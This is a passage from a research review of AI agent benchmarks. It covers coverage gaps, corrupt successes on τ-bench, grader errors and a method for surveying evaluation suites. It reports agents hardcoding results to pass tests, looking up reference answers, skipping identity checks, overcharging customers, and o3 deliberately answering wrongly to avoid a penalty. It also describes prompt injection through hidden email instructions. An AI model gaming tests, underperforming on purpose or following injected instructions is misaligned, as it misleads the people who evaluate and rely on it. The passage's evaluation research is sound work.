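The same 40 benchmarks are much less concentrated on outcomes. Li and colleagues recorded the level at which each one assesses safety. Sixteen test whether the agent took a particular forbidden action, 11 test for a pattern of behaviour across scenarios, 10 test whether the completed task had an unsafe result, and three test for underlying tendencies, such as a willingness to scheme.

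This finding fits the purpose of safety benchmarks. A benchmark that tests whether an agent sent confidential data to an attacker has to check for the sending itself, whether or not the agent completed the user's task. The finding also weakens the argument that designers neglect conduct because code can't check it, since Li and colleagues classify 28 of the 40 benchmarks as using rule-based scoring.

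However, an action-level score doesn't always judge the trajectory. AgentDojo tests prompt injection, where instructions hidden in material such as an email redirect the agent. Li and colleagues count it as action-level because it measures whether the attack succeeded, but they also say it does this by checking the state of the environment. So some of the 16 may still depend on the end state, but check it for a different event, such as a successful attack.

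Of the 40 safety benchmarks, 24 measure only unsafe behaviour, not useful work. An agent that refused every refund could do very well on such a test, because it would never issue a wrong one. Of the others, 12 report safety and usefulness separately, three combine them in a single score, and one checks for needless refusals. A suite that takes its success rate from one benchmark and its safety score from another may therefore not measure how an agent behaves when it has to be safe and useful in the same run.

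Li and colleagues also compared how four of the benchmarks rank 12 models. They used Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement. W was 0.10, lower than the average of about 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. GPT-5.4 was among the safest models on AgentHarm, which tests harmful requests from users, but every AgentDojo attack against it succeeded. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and the safest on AgentDojo.

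The comparison is limited, partly because one of the benchmarks, InjecAgent, barely separates the models. Ten of the 11 in the calculation had an unsafe rate of zero. (A twelfth model was left out because it lacked an AgentHarm score.) The benchmarks also differ in the risks they test, their environments and their graders, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the disagreement. Still, the disagreement is a good reason not to treat one safety score as a summary of an agent's conduct.

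The first author made the initial assignments to risk categories, and three language models then checked them for mistakes. The models suggested no change to 99.1% of the cells, but Li and colleagues warn that this figure probably overstates reliability because the models saw the existing answers. The check covered the table of risks, and Li and colleagues report no equivalent check for the counts of actions, patterns and outcomes.

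### What the counts establish together

The reviews mostly measure different things:

| Review | Sample | Closest figure on trajectories | Closest figure on recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazaheri and Mazaheri | 15 benchmarks | 3 strong, all sets of recorded runs | None, because recovery is part of control |
| Chen and colleagues | 64 benchmarks, mostly robotic or embodied | 15 process-diagnostic | 3 test whether the agent can judge its own success |
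| Jafari Meimandi and colleagues | 84 papers | None | None, because error recovery is part of safety |
| Wang and colleagues | 25 benchmark entries | 16 fully release run records | 0 score repairs |
| Li and colleagues | 40 safety benchmarks | 16 judge particular actions | 0 have robustness as a main target |

Yehudai and colleagues surveyed benchmarks without counting them and named cost-efficiency, safety, robustness and fine-grained evaluation as the main gaps. Their list fits the AgentAtlas result on efficiency and the lack of robustness benchmarks. Their inclusion of safety fits less well with the 40 safety benchmarks, although many of those are very recent.

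The best-supported conclusion is that benchmarks rarely test recovery, meaning whether agents notice, contain or repair mistakes. Several groups of researchers looked for such tests, using different definitions, and found few or none. There is also reasonable support for a weaker claim about trajectories, that capability benchmarks seldom score conduct in a way that would explain a failure. The only review that directly counted what benchmarks report found that a majority report more than outcomes, so the reviews don't show that most report outcomes alone.

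These results aren't fully independent, because the samples overlap. WebArena and AgentDojo each appear in three of them, so some of the agreement comes from different people coding the same benchmarks. The coders sometimes disagree about a benchmark. For example, Mazaheri and Mazaheri give AgentDojo partial credit for memory, while Wang and colleagues give it none.

All the reviews also count each benchmark or paper once, however widely people use it, so a robotics benchmark with a handful of users has the same weight as SWE-bench Verified. If companies and leaderboards rely mostly on a few outcome-scored benchmarks, the scores people see would be tilted further toward outcomes than these counts suggest, but none of the reviews measured this.

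### Snapshots, with hints of change

None of the reviews coded benchmarks from successive years in the same way and compared the share in each category, so they can't show whether coverage bias is growing or shrinking. Li and colleagues report that the number of agent safety benchmarks rose from two in 2023 to 40 by early 2026. But the total number of agent benchmarks also multiplied, so these counts don't show whether safety benchmarks now make up a larger share.

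A few signs suggest that designers have begun to fill the gaps. The three sets of labelled runs in AgentAtlas all date from 2026. The six safety benchmarks that test an agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown, appeared in 2025 or 2026. Going by their listed venues, so did all eight benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' sample that explicitly evaluate Verify or Anticipate. However, about 70% of that sample is equally recent, so this result is only slightly different from what chance would produce.

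## How outcome scores misstate what an agent can do

A run can get a high outcome score even if the company using the agent would reject it, or if the agent copied the answer instead of working it out. An average score can also hide how much an agent's results vary and what they cost. Other errors come from faulty tasks and graders, and measuring more kinds of behaviour wouldn't fix those.

### Passes that hide violations

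Cao and colleagues measured how often corrupt success occurs. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, checks an agent's actions and messages against its instructions and the data its tools returned. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, four times per task, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. GPT-5 also served as the LLM judge. For each run it read the policy, the expected solution and the whole transcript, and among other things it judged six points:

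- **Policy compliance:** Did the agent's actions follow the policy?
- **Policy faithfulness:** Did it describe the policy correctly?
- **Execution consistency:** Did its claims about its actions match what it did?
- **Data faithfulness:** Did the prices, dates and other details in its messages match the tools' results?
- **Intent adherence:** Did it respect the customer's stated wishes?
- **Question fulfilment:** Did it answer every direct question or explain why it couldn't?

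Each answer counts as 1 or 0. The gated score multiplies all six answers by τ-bench's own reward, so a single violation turns a pass into a fail. The careless refund agent would fail at least two gates because it skipped the identity check and misdescribed the refund rules.

| Model and domain | Success rate | Gated success rate | Corrupt share of successes | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
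| GPT-5, retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Kimi, retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Mistral, retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Kimi, airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Mistral, airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The corrupt share is the drop in success rate divided by the original rate. For Mistral in retail, that is (0.68 − 0.16) / 0.68, or 76%.

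In retail, Mistral beats Kimi on τ-bench's own score, but Kimi leads clearly after gating. GPT-5 may have judged its own runs leniently, but that can't explain a reversal between two other models. The judge's ordinary mistakes probably can't explain it either. Even if the judge wrongly rejected no Kimi successes, more than a fifth of the Mistral successes it rejected (0.11 / 0.52) would have to be valid to close the 0.11 gap.

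Some of these violations would have mattered a lot to customers. In one run that got full marks, Kimi moved a customer to the right flight but gave the departure time as 5 p.m., when the tool had returned 11 p.m. In another run that got full marks, Mistral charged a customer $209 after the customer had agreed to $69.

Cao and colleagues checked the judge in three ways. For 238 flags about unnecessary or forbidden actions, they compared the agent's actions with the expected ones, and the comparison supported 215 flags. Human reviewers confirmed 134 (89%) of a random sample of 150 flags of other types. The team also read all 131 airline runs that the judge had labeled corrupt and agreed with 124 of the labels. Removing the seven mislabeled runs would lower the airline shares in the table by only about two to four percentage points. These checks don't measure how many violations the judge missed,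 so the true shares could also be higher.

Not every violation was the agent's fault. In one airline task, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change a ticket and offered a new booking instead. The simulated customer accepted the offer and ended the conversation in the same message, which left GPT-5 no chance to make the booking. The judge recorded a failure to carry out a promised action. If GPT-5 had made the booking, τ-bench would have failed the run, because the expected result was an unchanged database. (The run also contained a real violation, since GPT-5 had tried to transfer a customer who had refused a transfer.)

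The gates also weight all violations equally, so a wrong statement about free bags counts as much as a wrong charge. Two of the six gates need a written policy, which τ-bench provides but many other tasks lack.

### The rate depends on the rules

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) found an even higher rate of violations in successful runs. The paper introduces AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and LLM judges to check for violations. For the airline tasks of τ²-bench, AgentPex extracted 68 rules about the agent's messages and 36 about the order of its steps. Of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 58 runs with a perfect τ²-bench reward, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation.

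Much of the 83% probably comes from one rule, which forbids the agent to write to the customer in the same message as a tool call. Across all 140 Claude runs, successful or not, breaches of this rule made up 449 of 723 recorded violations. Sharma and colleagues say 128 runs were involved. If they mean that 128 runs broke this rule, only 12 did not, so at least 46 of the 58 perfect runs must have broken it. They don't report what the 83% would be without the rule.

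Counting violations can also hide the serious ones. OpenAI's o4-mini never mixed text with a tool call, and it scored highest for following the required workflow, with 80.6 out of 100 compared with Claude's 59.2. But it was the only one of the three models tested to skip required authentication before changing an account, which it did seven times. An airline would probably worry more about those seven violations than about Claude's 449.

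Some of the steps AgentPex checks for don't come from the company. In one run, Claude cancelled two duplicate bookings as the customer had asked. AgentPex flagged the agent for not looking up the bookings again afterwards, a step from a plan that AgentPex had generated itself. Checking again may be good practice, but skipping it isn't clearly a breach of the airline's rules.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a much shorter list for τ-bench. Their LLM judge checked for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and cases where the agent let a customer get around the policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. The newest leading models broke these rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare.

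These studies used different models, tasks and rules, so no single rate of corrupt success applies to agents in general. To find its own rate, a company first has to decide which rules matter and how much.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

An agent can also pass without using the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* looked for such cases in 1,634 transcripts from AssistantBench (web research), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench (reproducing research results). A language model searched the transcripts for six kinds of behaviour, including shortcuts, and people checked a sample of what it flagged.

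In eight AssistantBench cases, the agent found the reference answer online, either in the published dataset or in a paper. Other agents guessed from common patterns instead of doing the required search. On CORE-Bench and SciCode, some wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. The share of all passes that came from shortcuts isn't reported, so these cases show that agents took shortcuts but not how much this raised the scores.

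The scaffold can also give the model a shortcut. τ-bench's official repository includes a scaffold that shows the model worked examples, some of which were actual benchmark tasks. The leaderboard team discovered this only after paying for the evaluations, and excluded the results.

Failures can be equally hard to interpret. Web benchmarks give a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because doing too well would bring a penalty. Its low score would then reflect a choice to underperform.

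Logs can show that an agent saw an answer, but not that seeing it changed the result. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, tested this using 135 questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark based on Wikipedia. They gave three small open models access to sources under three conditions. The first used only the original sources, the second added a statement of the correct answer to one source, and the third added a matching statement with a wrong answer. Each model searched the sources through four interfaces, which gave 540 runs per condition.

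| Model | Original sources | Correct answer added | Wrong answer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% |

For example, a model was asked who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais's second film. It answered incorrectly from the original sources, answered correctly once a source named Alain Robbe-Grillet, and repeated the wrong name when the source contained that name instead.

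The last two columns differ by 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points, so success depended heavily on whether the planted answer was correct. This difference combines the help from a correct answer with the harm from a wrong one. Planting the correct answer raised success by 11.3 to 18.0 points compared with using the original sources.

Planted answers also affected the comparison between models. The larger Qwen model led the smaller one by 5.0 points with the original sources, but trailed it by 0.6 points when both could find the planted answers. The experiment shows that a leaked answer can hide a real difference in ability, but not that the order reversed, because the 0.6-point difference is well within the margin of error.

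Luo and Peng also tried to detect the leaks automatically by looking for a single source that covered both the question and the agent's answer. When one source contained the whole answer, this method distinguished leaked successes from earned ones well, with an AUC of at least 0.925. They then split the answer across two sources that the agent had to combine. Success still depended on the planted information, with gaps of 11.8 and 14.6 points for the two models tested, but the AUC fell to 0.38 and 0.14. Searching logs for pages that contain the answer could therefore miss an agent that pieces it together from several pages.

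Luo and Peng planted the answers themselves, so their results don't show how often agents find leaked answers in ordinary evaluations. The models they tested are also much weaker than current leading ones.

### Variation and cost behind an average

Two agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in how predictable they are. Rabanser and colleagues studied this in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using 12 metrics. They ran each task five times on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and on τ-bench's airline domain, where they used only 26 of the 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

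One metric, outcome consistency, is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. Suppose agent A always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while agent B succeeds in 80% of its runs on every task. Both have an 80% success rate, but A's consistency is 1 and B's is (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. A company could avoid A's failures by giving it only the tasks it always completes, but B might fail on any task.

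Consistency was modest for all the models. Agents tended to take similar kinds of actions across runs, but in different orders. They handled tool failures fairly well, but some did noticeably worse when given reworded instructions. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy improved substantially, but the overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and how well an agent's confidence predicts success, rose only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA.

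An agent that fails a task every time gets a consistency score of 1, so a high score doesn't always mean the agent performs well. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggested that this is because larger models have more ways of solving a task. Weak models may also score high on outcome consistency because they fail the same tasks every time. Variation in the order of steps may be harmless, since many tasks have several valid paths. Measuring outcome consistency doesn't require judging trajectories, so evaluators can use existing graders if they have the resources for extra runs.

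Success rates also leave out cost. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found that on the web-browsing benchmark Online Mind2Web, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 to evaluate and another cost $171. Their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

Cost figures can be wrong too. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found that this leaderboard often counted the same model call twice. Of 134 evaluations with usable logs, 70 had exactly double the correct usage and 46 had the correct amount. One evaluation listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99. Of the two Online Mind2Web costs, one is about 9 times the other. If the error affected only one of them, the true ratio would be about 5 or 18, depending on which. The cheaper agent would still be much cheaper, but the same error could erase or reverse smaller differences.

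Unnecessary steps can also waste time and money. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) compared agents' steps on OSWorld with the steps people needed for the same tasks, and found that even the best agents took more steps than necessary. The extra steps matter if someone is waiting for the result or paying for every step, but much less if the agent works overnight at low cost.

### Errors that wider coverage would not fix

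A different problem is that an agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing. According to Zhu and colleagues, an agent that returns empty responses passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passes 35%. Adding a benchmark for recovery or security to the suite would not change that 38%. Evaluators have to repair the airline tasks or their grader, or at least compare every agent's score with the score of an agent that does nothing.

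Liu found an error in the opposite direction, also on the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. τ-bench calculates its reward only when a conversation formally ends. That happens when the agent calls a tool that closes the case, such as a transfer to a human, or when the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold, Generalist, often sent a closing message and exited without triggering either, so the grader never ran and the leaderboard recorded a failure.

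Liu compared two scaffolds, Generalist and Tool-Calling, on nine models and the 41 airline tasks that require the agent to read or change the database. Tool-Calling was written for the benchmark, and 98% of its runs were graded, compared with only 51% of Generalist's. Generalist's published success rate was 0.30, 13 points behind Tool-Calling's. When Liu graded the ungraded runs by replaying the agents' saved actions, Generalist's rate rose to 0.43 and the gap closed.

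Most of this gain came from tasks where the correct solution only reads the database, so any run that leaves it unchanged passes. Tool-Calling already benefited from that rule, so the corrected comparison is fairer, but both scores still include credit that an agent could earn by doing nothing. On tasks that require a change, Generalist's score rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. That smaller gain is more convincing because the agent had made the required change in all 23 of the newly passing runs.

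Trajectory records can contain the same sort of error. τ-bench grades a run by performing the reference solution in the agent's software environment, which adds the grader's actions to the agent's log. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of the leaderboard's 2,334 public airline records. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools, but the log showed the complete correct sequence. Anyone judging those trajectories could have credited the agent with the grader's work.

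The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the problems and added warnings in October 2026. By early November they had not corrected the archived records.

Graders also fail runs that should pass. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks of web and desktop work. Two language models labelled every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. The reviewers concluded that 15.3% of the failures had been scored wrongly. In 10.7% the agent had succeeded but the grader rejected the result, and in 4.7% the task was broken. In one OSWorld task, for example, the agent had to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

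If those proportions held for a benchmark with a 40% success rate, the grader would have wrongly rejected about 6% of all runs (0.60 × 0.107), and the corrected rate would be about 46%. But the sample contained only failures, so it can't show how many passes were wrong. Five of 23 WebArena failures were wrongly graded, compared with none of 24 from WorkArena, which checks the records and fields of a business application. With so few cases, WorkArena's true error rate could still be several per cent.

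Such faults can also distort repeated-run measures. Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in τ-bench's airline tasks caused the benchmark to understate leading agents' pass^5 by nearly 50%. An evaluator who accepted the original figure would blame the agents for inconsistency that partly came from the tasks.

### When an outcome score is enough

Despite these problems, good outcomes often accompany good work. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 24 problems that require scientific conclusions from raw data about where genes are active in tissue. A program checked the final answers, and four LLM judges scored the trajectories with rubrics that cover key decisions, such as choosing the right comparison or avoiding a known trap.

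Runs that passed had an average rubric score of 72.2%, compared with 45.8% for runs that failed, and rubric scores separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.79. The outcome score was therefore informative about the quality of the analysis, although only 47 of the 792 judged runs passed. Even among the tenth of runs with the highest rubric scores, only about a third reached the correct answer.

Diks and colleagues kept the outcome as the official score and used the rubrics to diagnose partial progress. They considered checking intermediate steps with code, but worried that specifying those steps would reveal the intended solution or push agents towards it. This concern is a strong argument for outcome scoring in open-ended research, where even experts may not foresee every valid method.

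Other studies found similar links. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* logs, agents that corrected a mistake during a run were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, and agents that checked their results also succeeded more often. In the AgentPex study, failed τ²-bench runs averaged 56.9 out of 100 for following rules about messages, while successful runs averaged 70.2.

These correlations are only a limited defence of outcome scores. The biology rubrics measure progress towards the correct conclusion, so they should correlate with success. They don't test whether an agent misled a customer or acted without permission. Many violations can also occur among successful runs even when the correlation across all runs is moderate, as the 83% from AgentPex shows.

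An outcome score is enough when the decision depends only on the result and the agent can't do lasting harm along the way. For example, a company might want a model to propose bug fixes in an isolated copy of its code, with an engineer reviewing each fix. The company could sensibly choose a model by the share of its fixes that pass good tests. That share wouldn't show how much work the engineers have left, though. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that project maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests.

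The outcome score also has to be sound. The grader must run on every attempt and inspect everything that matters in the final state, and an agent that does nothing should score close to zero. The agent shouldn't be able to look up the answers unless looking things up is part of the task. If the agent will work without supervision, evaluators also need repeated runs.

When an airline lets an agent issue refunds without review, each careless run affects a real customer. Whether an outcome score is enough still depends on what the airline is deciding. GPT-5 came first in both of τ-bench's domains with and without Cao and colleagues' gates, so an airline choosing the best of the three models would have picked it either way. But an airline deciding whether GPT-5 was good enough to use would have seen a 60% success rate on airline tasks, when only 44% of the runs succeeded without a detected violation.

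## How to survey the coverage of an evaluation suite

A coverage survey compares what a suite scores with what someone wants to conclude from it. An airline could do one before letting an agent issue refunds alone, to see whether its tests would detect a skipped identity check or a mistake the agent left uncorrected. The procedure has seven steps. The surveyor should write down the claim and the axes before opening any benchmark, because axes taken from existing benchmarks can't reveal what they all leave out.

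### 1. State the claim

A useful claim names the agent, the work and the decision that depends on the result. "Our agent is good at customer service" is too vague to guide a survey. An airline could instead write, "This model, in this scaffold, can refund economy bookings by chat without human review, and will follow our refund policy." If an employee approves every refund and the airline only wants to choose between three models, the claim is narrower and the suite has less to cover.

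Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *ECBD*, present evidence-centred benchmark design, a method for getting from a claim to a test. They adapted it from educational testing, which treats an exam as a way of collecting evidence about what a student can do. The designer first states the intended use: what the benchmark evaluates, who will use the results and how they should interpret them. The designer then makes five groups of decisions, called modules, based on that intended use.

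| Module | What the designer decides | A question for the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What to measure | Does the agent check identity before opening a booking? |
| Content | The pool of test items | Which requests give it a chance to skip the check? |
| Adaptation | How to instruct or set up the system | Which prompts, tools and policy text does the scaffold supply? |
| Assembly | Which items to use | Are there enough impostors among the customers? |
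| Evidence | What to extract from each response, and how to combine it | Does the grader read the tool calls or only the final database? |

Benchmark designers can use a worksheet of 20 questions to describe each design choice, justify it and support it with evidence. A surveyor can fill in the same worksheet for an existing benchmark. Liu, Blodgett and colleagues did this for three language-model benchmarks and found that the designers described their choices more often than they justified them. For one of the benchmarks, HELM, the designers reused a set of yes/no questions to measure social bias, among other things, but didn't explain how those questions could reveal it.

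For agents, the evidence module needs the closest reading, because a task can require an identity check that its grader never looks for.

### 2. Choose the axes

The simplest way to find axes is to list the ways the claim could be false and use each one as an axis. The airline's agent could refund the wrong amount, open another customer's booking, change a booking without the customer's confirmation, misstate the rules, obey instructions hidden in an attachment, or fail to correct its own mistake.

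A general checklist can catch omissions. Mazaheri and Mazaheri illustrate each of their six control decisions with a small scenario. For "stop", the user asks the agent to rename a file that already has the new name. The list above lacks the airline equivalent, in which a customer asks to cancel a booking that is already cancelled.

The people who write the claim may also forget whole areas of work, and an outside standard helps them notice the gaps. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, used two such standards. O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, divides work into 41 general activities, and BIAN, a banking-industry standard, defines 38 business areas such as payments. Hudson assigned 452 public benchmarks to the O\*NET activities and linked those activities to the BIAN business areas.

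Public benchmarks covered only 24 of the 41 activities. More than 300 benchmarks involved processing information, but none involved negotiating and resolving conflicts, coaching others or operating vehicles. Hudson kept the 17 empty activities in the table to show the gaps. A bank whose agent will handle complaints, for example, could see that no public benchmark tests negotiation.

Measured coverage depends heavily on how the surveyor maps benchmarks to the standard. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, reported that 43 agent benchmarks covered 35 of the same 41 activities (85.4%). Their sample included simulated social situations and physical work, which may account for part of the difference from Hudson's figure. They also had a language model list every activity relevant to each task's instructions, so a single task could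 cover an activity, whereas Hudson assigned whole benchmarks. Neither figure measures whether a grader scored the activities.

*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) suggests a stricter mapping that includes the activities the finished work requires and excludes incidental actions. If an agent has to search a help page to find the refund form, for example, the task shouldn't count as coverage of research.

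O\*NET describes kinds of work, and none of its activities is "asks before making an irreversible change". An airline that relied on O\*NET alone could test every customer service activity and still miss the careless refund agent. The airline needs O\*NET to check the range of work covered, and its own claim and written policy to decide which aspects of conduct to test.

### 3. Fix the list of benchmarks

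The sampling frame is the full list from which a survey draws its benchmarks. For a company's own suite, it should contain everything anyone cites in support of the claim, including internal tests and benchmarks the team ran but left out of its report. The surveyor also needs to decide how to count versions, such as whether τ-bench and τ²-bench are one benchmark or two, before seeing the results, because deciding afterward makes it easy to choose the more flattering count.

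A survey of a whole field needs a search that others can repeat. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences:

1. They started with 46,114 articles.
2. A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,189.
3. A language model applied three of the four inclusion rules and left 522.
4. Twenty-nine expert reviewers applied all four rules and kept 445.

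The language model achieved an F1 score of 84% on 50 articles that people had already sorted. F1 combines two kinds of error, wrongly keeping an article and wrongly dropping one. Wrongly dropped articles matter more here, because the reviewers never see them. The frame also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish only on their websites, which would be a serious omission in a survey of agent benchmarks.

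Following citations, as Wang and colleagues did, can find work that a keyword search would miss, but it can't support an estimate for all benchmarks.

Surveys of large benchmarks may also need to sample tasks. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues examined 10,288 of 72,342 tasks, sampling large benchmarks in batches of five tasks until coverage nearly stopped rising. This saves money but can miss rare behaviours, which are often the ones a coverage survey is meant to find. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of tasks, a random sample of 50 tasks has about a 61% chance of missing it (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61).

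### 4. Write the codebook

A codebook tells coders how to score each benchmark on each axis. It should keep the three levels that Mazaheri and Mazaheri use, but with a concrete test for each. For confirmation, the entry could read:

- **0, absent:** No task involves a change that needs the customer's consent.
- **1, exercised:** Some tasks involve such a change, but an agent that doesn't ask can get the same score as one that does.
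- **2, scored directly:** An agent that makes the change without asking always gets a lower score, or a label that records the omission.

To choose between 1 and 2, the coder imagines two runs that are identical except that the agent behaves well on this axis in one and badly in the other. The benchmark gets a 2 only if the two runs must receive different scores or labels. This prevents the common error of giving a 2 because the behaviour usually helps the agent succeed. Good planning, for example, usually helps, but a badly planned run can still pass.

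The wording of an axis can change its code. In the refund example, the careless agent cancelled the Denver trip and later reinstated it. A comparison of final databases should be coded 2 for "leaves no wrong cancellation at the end" but 1 for "never makes a wrong cancellation".

Merging levels 1 and 2 can greatly inflate coverage. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo et al., 2026) maps 15,934 papers about language models to 14 mental abilities. It records strong evidence when an ability is a central subject of a paper and weak evidence when the ability appears only indirectly. Pragmatic language, which includes understanding hints and figures of speech, was a central subject in 560 papers and appeared only indirectly in another 2,192. Counting both would raise its share of papers from 3.5% to 17.3%.

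Outcome and recovery should each have their own axis, which they lack in Mazaheri and Mazaheri's audit. The recovery entry should count only repairs of the agent's own errors, not of faults present at the start.

Some cases don't fit the three levels well, and the coder can record why in a short note. Wang and colleagues point out that τ-bench, for example, keeps information from one turn to the next in the booking database, outside the agent. A coder who noticed only that the information persists might credit the benchmark with testing memory. Wang and colleagues use a separate symbol for this external storage, and another for benchmarks where coverage varies between groups of tasks.

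The codebook also needs a rule for labelled recordings of other agents' runs. In a survey of a company's suite, these should score a 2 only if someone can apply the same labels to runs by the agent under test.

### 5. Read the graders as well as the papers

A benchmark's paper describes what its designers meant to score, but the released code may score less. For example, a coder who read only the list of τ²-bench's possible checks might give its phone-support tasks a 2 for the agent's actions, although those tasks are scored only on the final state.

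Wang and colleagues consult the released data and grading code first, then the paper and its appendices, then other documentation. If a paper claims to test a capability but its authors released no matching labels or traces, the benchmark can't get the top rating. If a benchmark's designers released nothing, it can get the middle rating at most. These rules are strict on new and commercial benchmarks, but they make each rating easy to dispute, because anyone who finds a relevant label or metric can point to it.

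Liu, Blodgett and colleagues read only papers for their case studies. That suited their interest in how designers document their choices, but it wouldn't be enough for a coverage survey.

If the grader accepts saved runs, coders can run the comparison they imagined in step 4. They write two runs that are identical except that the agent asks for confirmation in only one of them, then submit both. If both get the same score and the same labels, the benchmark gets a 1 at most. This takes longer than reading the code, so it makes sense to do it only for the axes that matter most to the claim. Coders should also record the grader's version and the lines that justify each 2.

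### 6. Use two independent coders

Two people should apply the codebook separately and compare their answers before discussing them. Suppose they each decide whether 20 benchmarks score recovery directly:

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| First coder: no | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| Total | 6 | 14 | 20 |

They agree on 17 of the 20, so their raw agreement is 0.85. But two people who often answer "no" will agree fairly often by chance. The first coder says yes to 5 of the 20 and the second to 6. If their answers were unrelated, they would both say yes with probability 5/20 × 6/20 = 0.075 and both say no with probability 15/20 × 14/20 = 0.525, so chance agreement is 0.075 + 0.525 = 0.60.

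Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the coders achieve:

κ = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It is especially useful for rare behaviours, because raw agreement can be high even when the coders never agree on an example of the behaviour. Suppose both coders say no to 18 of 20 benchmarks, and each says yes to a different one of the remaining two. Raw agreement is 0.90, but chance agreement is 0.905, so kappa is about −0.05.

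Surveys use several versions of kappa, whose values aren't interchangeable. Bean and colleagues had 46 of their 445 papers reviewed twice and reported an average Brennan–Prediger kappa of 0.524 over 30 questions. This version assumes that random answers would be spread evenly over the options. For the table above, chance agreement would then be 0.50, and kappa would be 0.70 instead of 0.625. For the full scale of 0, 1 and 2, a weighted kappa is better because it treats a disagreement between 0 and 2 as worse than one between 1 and 2.

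The coders' disagreements also show how much the main result could change. In the example, both coders found direct scoring of recovery in four benchmarks and at least one coder found it in seven, so coverage is between 20% and 35%. A survey should report this range and kappa, both calculated before the coders discuss their disagreements. It should report kappa for each axis because a high average can hide poor agreement on the axis that matters most.

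Language models can do much of the labelling, but this check is still needed. Fang and colleagues had three models label every paper and a fourth settle difficult cases. Two experts then labelled 50 papers, with a kappa of 0.70. That figure measures only how well the experts agreed with each other. Measuring the models' accuracy would require comparing their final labels with the experts' labels.

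### 7. Tabulate and weight

The basic table has a row for each benchmark, a column for each axis, and a 0, 1 or 2 in each cell. Counting the 2s in a column gives every benchmark equal importance, which can be misleading if a few of them dominate the headline score. Suppose the airline's suite has four parts:

| Part of the suite | Share of headline score | Outcome | Confirmation | Hidden instructions | Recovery |
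|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund tasks | 60% | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rebooking tasks | 30% | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Confirmation checks | 10% | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack tests | 0% (reported separately) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Parts with a 2** | | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| **Headline share with a 2** | | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

By count, half the suite scores outcomes and a quarter scores confirmation, but outcomes determine 90% of the headline score. An agent could stop asking for confirmation and lose at most ten points, and it could obey every hidden instruction without losing any. The airline should report both rows, because the attack tests exist and someone may read their results, even though they don't affect the headline score.

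In a survey of a field, the corresponding weight is how much people use each benchmark. If 4 of the 20 benchmarks that designers have built score recovery, the simple share is 20%. If those four account for only 6 of the 200 results that companies published in the past year, the weighted share is 3%, which is closer to what readers of model announcements see.

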